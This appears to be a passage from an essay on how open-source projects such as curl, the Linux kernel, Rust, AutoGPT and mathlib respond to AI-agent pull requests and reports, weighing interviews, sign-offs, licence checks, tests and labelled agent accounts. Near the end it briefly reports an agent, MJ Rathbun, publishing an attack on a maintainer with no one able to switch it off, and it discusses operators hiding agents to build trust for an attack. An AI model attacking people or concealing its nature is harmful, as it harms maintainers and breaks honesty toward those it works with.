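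A project could question a random sample instead. Suppose 40 newcomers each send one pull request in a week, and each conversation takes 20 minutes, including scheduling. Talking to all of them would take more than 13 hours, and talking to one in ten would take 80 minutes. An operator who sent one request through an agent would have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a conversation. An operator who sent 30 would have a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰). Random questioning would therefore discourage operators from sending many requests but do little to stop those who send only one.

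Interviews would also discourage people. Some contributors are deaf, have a stammer or find unscheduled questions from strangers very difficult. Some live many time zones away from the maintainers, and others keep their identity private for good reasons. Someone who reads and writes English slowly but well may be unable to defend a design aloud. Any of these things may cause a poor interview, and a maintainer who has never met the contributor cannot easily tell which.

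Written rules can more easily make exceptions for translation and proofreading. Matplotlib lets contributors use AI to translate or proofread their comments if the wording stays close to the original, LLVM allows the same kind of help with descriptions, and NumPy has a separate policy for translation. Kubernetes' rule on replying to reviewers has no such exception, so a contributor who uses AI to translate their own answer would technically break it.

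### Rules that train future maintainers

Many maintainers would accept most of these criticisms and still keep the rule. They review newcomers' work partly to train the people who will one day run the project. According to LLVM's policy, maintainers used to review almost anything, "simply because posting a change for review was a sign of interest", and helping those people was an investment in future contributors. Xarray's policy lists developers' ability to acquire new skills among its aims. The *Policy on generative AI* of silx, a library used in X-ray science, bans AI from easy issues because their value is "for a human to learn by doing". The Kubernetes maintainers also want review to pass knowledge from one person to another.

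Requiring contributors to explain their work can help train maintainers even if the rule never catches anyone. A beginner who expects questions about a change has a reason to study it first, and one who must answer without AI will find out what they have not understood. Most of the benefit comes from people who intend to follow the rule, and they don't need to be detected. Homework works on the same reasoning, since it teaches the students who do it even if a few copy. Evidence that these rules produce more maintainers is lacking, however.

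Undetected agents do raise the cost of teaching. Suppose a maintainer spends an hour coaching each newcomer, and one person in ten stays with the project. If all the newcomers are people, each lasting contributor costs ten hours of coaching. If a share p of the newcomers are agents, the cost is

10 / (1 − p) hours.

It rises to about 13 hours if a quarter are agents, 20 if half are, and 100 if nine in ten are. The rule can therefore still work when some agents go undetected, but beyond a certain point the maintainers will stop coaching strangers. Asking brief questions at the start could help by showing who replies at all. McGugan (2026) writes in *AI_POLICY.md* that the people behind poor AI-generated pull requests to his projects never follow up on comments.

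McGugan, who develops open-source software, does not ask contributors to understand their work. He accepts AI-generated pull requests if they fill in the project's form, name the agent and link to a discussion in which he has already approved the solution. He relies on his own understanding when he approves the solution. This can work for a project whose owner expects to keep maintaining it. But LLVM is too large for any one person to understand, and its maintainers will need successors who learned the code while having their work reviewed.

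## Holding a person responsible whoever did the work

Like McGugan, many larger projects accept agents' code, and they try to avoid asking who or what made a contribution. Either their maintainers want a person to answer for the contribution, or they check it so closely that its origin makes little difference. Most of the 67 projects that Yang and colleagues studied take one of these two approaches.

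There is a strong case for holding a person responsible for a contribution, whoever did the work. A fault in a program does the same damage whether a person or an agent wrote it, so maintainers have to look for faults either way. Working out who wrote the code is extra work, and detectors and maintainers often get it wrong. Under this rule, a project can hold a contributor to a promise even if an agent wrote every line, and someone who uses AI because of an injury has no reason to hide it. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a tool for customising the command line, write that they are "not interested in policing tooling".

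Jynn Nelson, who drafted the Rust Project's policy, makes the best case against this view. Reviewers spend much of their time deciding whether a change is a good idea at all, and Nelson considers the code the smallest part of the change. Reviewers care more about whether the author understands the change and has planned how it will develop. Checking the code doesn't show either, and a signature shows only that somebody has promised both.

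### Signing for a contribution

Linux kernel developers end each patch with a "Signed-off-by" line containing their name. By adding it, they agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The certificate contains no promise that the code works or that the contributor will fix it.

A contributor licence agreement has a similar purpose, but it is a contract that people usually sign once rather than for every change. Google's *GitHub CLA GitHub App* describes software that enforces these agreements by looking for a signed one on file when someone opens a pull request. If there is none, the software posts instructions for signing and updates the request once the contributor has followed them.

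The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding a sign-off to a patch, because only a person can legally certify the origin of code. The person who submits the patch must review everything the AI wrote, check the licensing, sign, and take full responsibility. An AI assistant may find a fault, write a program that demonstrates it, and prepare a fix, but it must leave the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself".

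The rule came from a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). They agreed that a person must answer for every patch and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the agreement, promised to write it down but did not commit to enforcing it.

Enforcement would be difficult, because a sign-off is only a line of text that records a promise. It doesn't show who typed it or whether that person read the patch. A sign-off is most useful when the name belongs to someone other developers know, who can answer questions and has a reputation to lose. A stranger's sign-off may be no more than a name and an email address. The XZ maintainer known as Jia Tan had done two years of good work, but the name did not lead to anyone who could be held responsible for the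 back door.

Even if a project knows a volunteer's real name, it can do little to them beyond refusing further work. It can remove faulty code, but it can't make the contributor fix it. A signature is more useful in a dispute over ownership, where the project can show who certified that they had the right to contribute the code.

### A licence agreement as a test for people

AutoGPT, an open-source project for building AI agents, receives many pull requests from agents. In an interview recounted in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, Nicholas Tindle, AutoGPT's founding AI engineer, said one way the maintainers handle them is to treat the licence agreement as a "human detector". Contributors have to sign it in a browser, on a separate website, after logging in with their GitHub account. Agents are currently bad at this, and most maintainers don't want an agent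 to have a browser with broad access to their account. If nobody has signed after a week, the project closes the request and invites the contributor to sign and reopen it.

The article has no figures for how many agents this stopped, or how many people gave up or forgot. It also comes from a company that sells a coding agent and wants projects to stay open to agents' work. The method probably filters out some unattended agents whose operators never look at the request again. But it relies on agents being bad at using a browser, and AI companies are working to change that.

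Suppose Ana signs AutoGPT's agreement and then lets an agent open pull requests from her account. The project has her promise that she has the right to contribute, but no evidence that she has read any particular pull request. The record would look the same if an agent with access to her account had completed the form, so the signature shows only that someone or something with that access accepted the terms. A project that wants a person to answer for each change has to ask again each time, as the kernel project does, and even then it relies on contributors' honesty.

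Tindle has found another clue in the form that contributors fill in. AutoGPT's maintainers warned that they would automatically close requests that ignored the form, and agents began to follow it so carefully that the maintainers never had to close any that way. People follow the form less carefully, so Tindle is "going to be kinder" when a request departs from the form, assuming that a person probably wrote it.

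A licence check can also penalise contributors who disclose their use of AI. In *CLA Bot and AI Agents?* (csm10495), a contributor to CPython, the standard version of Python, describes a pull request that seemed to be stuck because its commits named GitHub Copilot as co-author, and a bot cannot sign the contributor licence agreement. The contributor considered recording the work under their own name alone, but found that odd too. Someone replied by asking whether the human contributor knows what is in the commits when an agent makes them, which the check could not settle.

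### Letting the work speak for itself

Other checks ignore the contributor. AutoGPT's maintainers require new code to pass automated tests, which must cover at least 80 per cent of the server code. Their form also asks for a test plan, in wording meant to get agents to run the program and try out the change. Agents respond well to such rules because they can see when a test fails and keep working until it passes. AutoGPT now receives hardly any broken pull requests, but it does receive working ones that don't fit the maintainers' plans.

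Tests work better for bug reports than for new features, because maintainers can confirm a bug themselves. The best evidence is a reproducer, a script or small program that triggers the bug on the maintainer's own computer. If a report doesn't include one, the maintainer has to write it, because the project needs it to test the fix. According to the kernel's rule, maintainers may ignore an AI-assisted report that lacks a reproducer.

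### curl's security reports

curl has tried this approach on a large scale. Its project rewarded people who found security flaws from April 2019, and Daniel Stenberg recounts what followed in *The pressure* and earlier posts on his blog. The rewards came to more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. For years, more than 15 per cent of reports turned out to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent. Some reports were obviously AI-generated. Others were merely bad, and Stenberg presumed that AI had misled their authors too.

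The rewards ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg had also considered charging a small fee for each report, which would have made mass submission expensive without requiring anyone to identify agents. He decided against it because international payments are complicated and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports had stopped being a problem for curl by April. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 per cent, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all showed signs of AI use, so a perfect detector of AI help would have been useless to curl because it would have flagged the good reports along with the bad.

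Better tools probably explain most of the improvement at both Stenberg's project and the kernel, though ending the rewards may have kept away people who only wanted money. Reports to Stenberg's project did fall sharply in the first weeks after the rewards ended. But when someone asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The kernel's security team saw a similar improvement. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, the developer Willy Tarreau writes that the team once received two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week because of AI slop, and in 2026 to between five and ten a day, most of them correct.

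Better reports made the maintainers' work harder. Someone has to confirm each real flaw, repair it, find out which versions contain it and write a public warning. Suppose, for illustration, that dismissing a report takes one hour and dealing with a real flaw takes ten. The maintainers would spend 145 hours on 100 reports if 5 per cent were real, and 470 hours, more than three times as many, on 200 reports if 15 per cent were real.

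Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had become worried about his hours. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, which he later called possibly their best decision in a long while. In October they released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities at once, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Later that month they began to handle less serious flaws in public, hoping more people would help. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains how outsiders can comment on each report and challenge the project's verdict.

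In rare conditions, the most serious of the 22 flaws could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's scanning service. In November the same service sent curl 45 reports in one email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
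| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The other verdicts show that correctness is too simple a standard. In 41 of the 45 cases, curl did have a fault, but many of the faults were theoretical and no user had ever run into them. The maintainers still had to read each long report to find that out, and Stenberg wondered whether the project should stay in the programme if its findings remained so trivial.

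### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a machine can come closer to checking work completely. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a program to check every step. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this lets people who have never met work together and use an AI's proof of a minor result without fearing that the AI made something up. The developers of unsorry rely on Lean's checker, which they call "the judge", for a swarm of AI agents that try to prove unproved statements from a public list.

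The checker can confirm that a statement follows from the rules, but not that it means what its author claims. For example, "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true and easy to prove, because there are no such numbers. An elaborate theorem can be empty in the same way without anyone noticing. *Palomar*, a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, lists what a reader has to verify. The proof must pass Lean's check, it must not rely on extra assumptions added as axioms, and the formal statement must match the description in ordinary language. Software can do most of the first two checks, but the third requires someone who understands both the formal statement and the description.

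A correct and meaningful theorem may still not belong in mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* tells contributors to consider whether mathematics departments teach or study the topic and whether it interests the maintainers, who will have to look after the code. It also asks for results in a general form that fits the rest of the library. In September 2025 mathlib had almost 2,000 open pull requests. The guide stated in March 2026 that AI-written code fell far short of the library's standards, and that a contribution from someone unwilling to learn Lean took more effort than it was worth. Models have improved since then, but even a better proof does not show that mathlib needs the theorem.

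Some AI users recognise this gap. In *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, Paris (2026) described to mathlib's community the 28,800 lines of Lean that a swarm of agents had written under his direction. He listed the parts that might be useful but did not claim they were ready for the library.

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed a separate library, "merely-true", for mathematics produced by AI. Software would accept any contribution that passed Lean's check, with no human review, and contributors could rewrite or delete one another's work. Contributors would still need an account with a known link to a person, laboratory or company, which the proposal calls "the only guard against bad behaviour". Lean can't guard against someone deleting half the theorems, because those that remain are still true. Even a project that relied entirely on a machine to check correctness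 would therefore need someone to answer for contributors' behaviour. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, likes the plan but expects arguments over deletions, which people would have to resolve.

In Tau Ceti, which launched in July 2026 according to Lean's website, AI agents write and review all the mathematics. They follow instructions written by people, which require the reviewing agents to look for empty statements and for definitions that do not mean what they should. People also decide what the library will contain, in a separate roadmap, and review changes to its infrastructure. The founders consider AI-written definitions untrustworthy at first, but expect trust to grow as others use them to prove further theorems, because a bad definition tends to cause problems later.

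Another archive, Lean Pool's *lean-pool*, uses an AI model to judge even whether a project fits and is significant. It holds 406 projects and almost 15 million lines. It can delegate that decision because most of its projects are independent, so a poor choice does little harm to the others. In mathlib, later work builds on earlier choices, and a mistake is hard to undo.

### If review time is what runs out

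Nelson's objection holds up well against this evidence. Automatic checks removed most broken code at AutoGPT, and curl's reports became accurate, yet people at both projects still had to make more decisions than they wanted. The Rust repository had 1,281 open pull requests when Nelson wrote. Tindle sees agents' contributions as "somebody else paying for your compute", but writing the code is a one-time expense, and whoever merges it has to maintain it for years.

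However, the objection doesn't show that a project has to tell people from agents. If Rust's reviewers learned that people had written all 1,281 requests by hand, the queue would be just as long. To shorten it, they would still need to receive fewer requests, reject more of them quickly or find someone else to do part of the work. According to Scientific Python's guide, Homebrew, which installs software on Apple and Linux computers, allows each contributor one open AI-assisted pull request at a time. AutoGPT's maintainers sometimes close a request and build the feature themselves, crediting the person who suggested it. SQLite, a widely used database, accepts bug reports from outsiders but not code.

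Tau Ceti's founders want the people who create costs to pay them. Contributors already pay for the AI that writes their code, and the founders intend large contributors to also pay for AI review, including for individuals who cannot afford it. That could work where an AI can do the reviewing. It would help Rust's reviewers less, because someone still has to decide which direction the language should take, however much computing time is donated.

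Contributors can still use extra accounts to get around individual limits, but a project only needs to count contributors to apply those limits and doesn't have to find out which are human.

### Tasks meant for learners

When a task exists to teach someone, it does matter who does the work. Shambaugh had left his Matplotlib task for a beginner, so even a correct fix from an agent defeated its purpose. A reviewer who judged only the code would wrongly accept such a fix, however skilled the reviewer was.

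The *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* for Blender, a 3D graphics program, calls for reviewers to know whether they are working with a person, so that they can decide when to make the effort of teaching. Under the Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code*, contributors may not use a language model on issues labelled as easy, and must ask before using one on an issue that comes with a mentor.

This affects only some of a project's work. A maintainer fixing a security flaw does not need to know whether the person who reported it will learn anything, and curl's maintainers rarely care. A project could judge most contributions on their merits and ask about the contributor only when beginners' tasks or long explanations are involved. Scientific Python advises maintainers to engage with the contributor and, if they respond, to treat them as a person even when an AI is visibly doing some of the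 work. Maintainers would still waste some time teaching agents that respond well, but that would not let a faulty change into the program.

The Rust Project's policy relies on similar reasoning. Authors must declare whether a language model wrote their pull request, so reviewers do not have to determine this themselves. Reviewers may not treat writing style as evidence, and they report doubtful cases privately to moderators. Nelson accepts that parts of the policy are unenforceable. The policy sets a clear duty to disclose so that moderators can act on what someone did without first proving what they intended.

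### Accounts openly run by agents

An operator could remove much of the doubt by giving each agent its own labelled account. Reviewers who want to teach could then skip the agent's requests, and those who care only about the code could review them. Copilot and Devin already work from accounts like this. The kernel project would still refuse their requests because it requires a person to send every patch.

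Operators have little reason to label an agent if the label gets its work rejected. Suppose an agent sends a project 20 pull requests a year, and the maintainers merge 15 per cent of those that seem to come from a person but only 10 per cent of those labelled as an agent's. The operator can expect three merges without a label and two with one. If the project removes all the work of any hidden agent it discovers, labelling leads to more merged work only when the chance of discovery is above one in three. If maintainers merged labelled work at the same 15 per cent rate, even a small risk of discovery would make labelling the better choice.

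These figures are invented, but they suggest that treating labelled agents fairly could help more than better detection. The Rust Project's policy partly does this by forbidding harassment of people for using a language model and requiring only volunteers to review work made with one. A shortage of volunteers could still leave labelled requests waiting longer than others, which would again reward concealment.

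Some projects give operators an incentive to be open about using agents. AutoGPT's maintainers place instructions for agents beside the code they apply to, which makes an agent's work more likely to pass. At Tau Ceti, labeling work as an agent's has no disadvantage, because only agents may write the code. The project's standard software for running agents also shows each one which tasks others have claimed, so operators avoid duplicating work.

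None of this would persuade an operator who wants a human-looking record of contributions or who is building up trust for an attack. Such operators gain by hiding what they are, so a project that welcomes labelled agents still has to check unlabelled work.

An account labelled as an agent also needs an identifiable owner. MJ Rathbun was openly an agent, but when it published its attack on Shambaugh, the maintainers had no one to contact who could switch it off. The approach in merely-true, which requires a known person or organisation behind every account, would have given them a name, but a delegated personhood credential would not.
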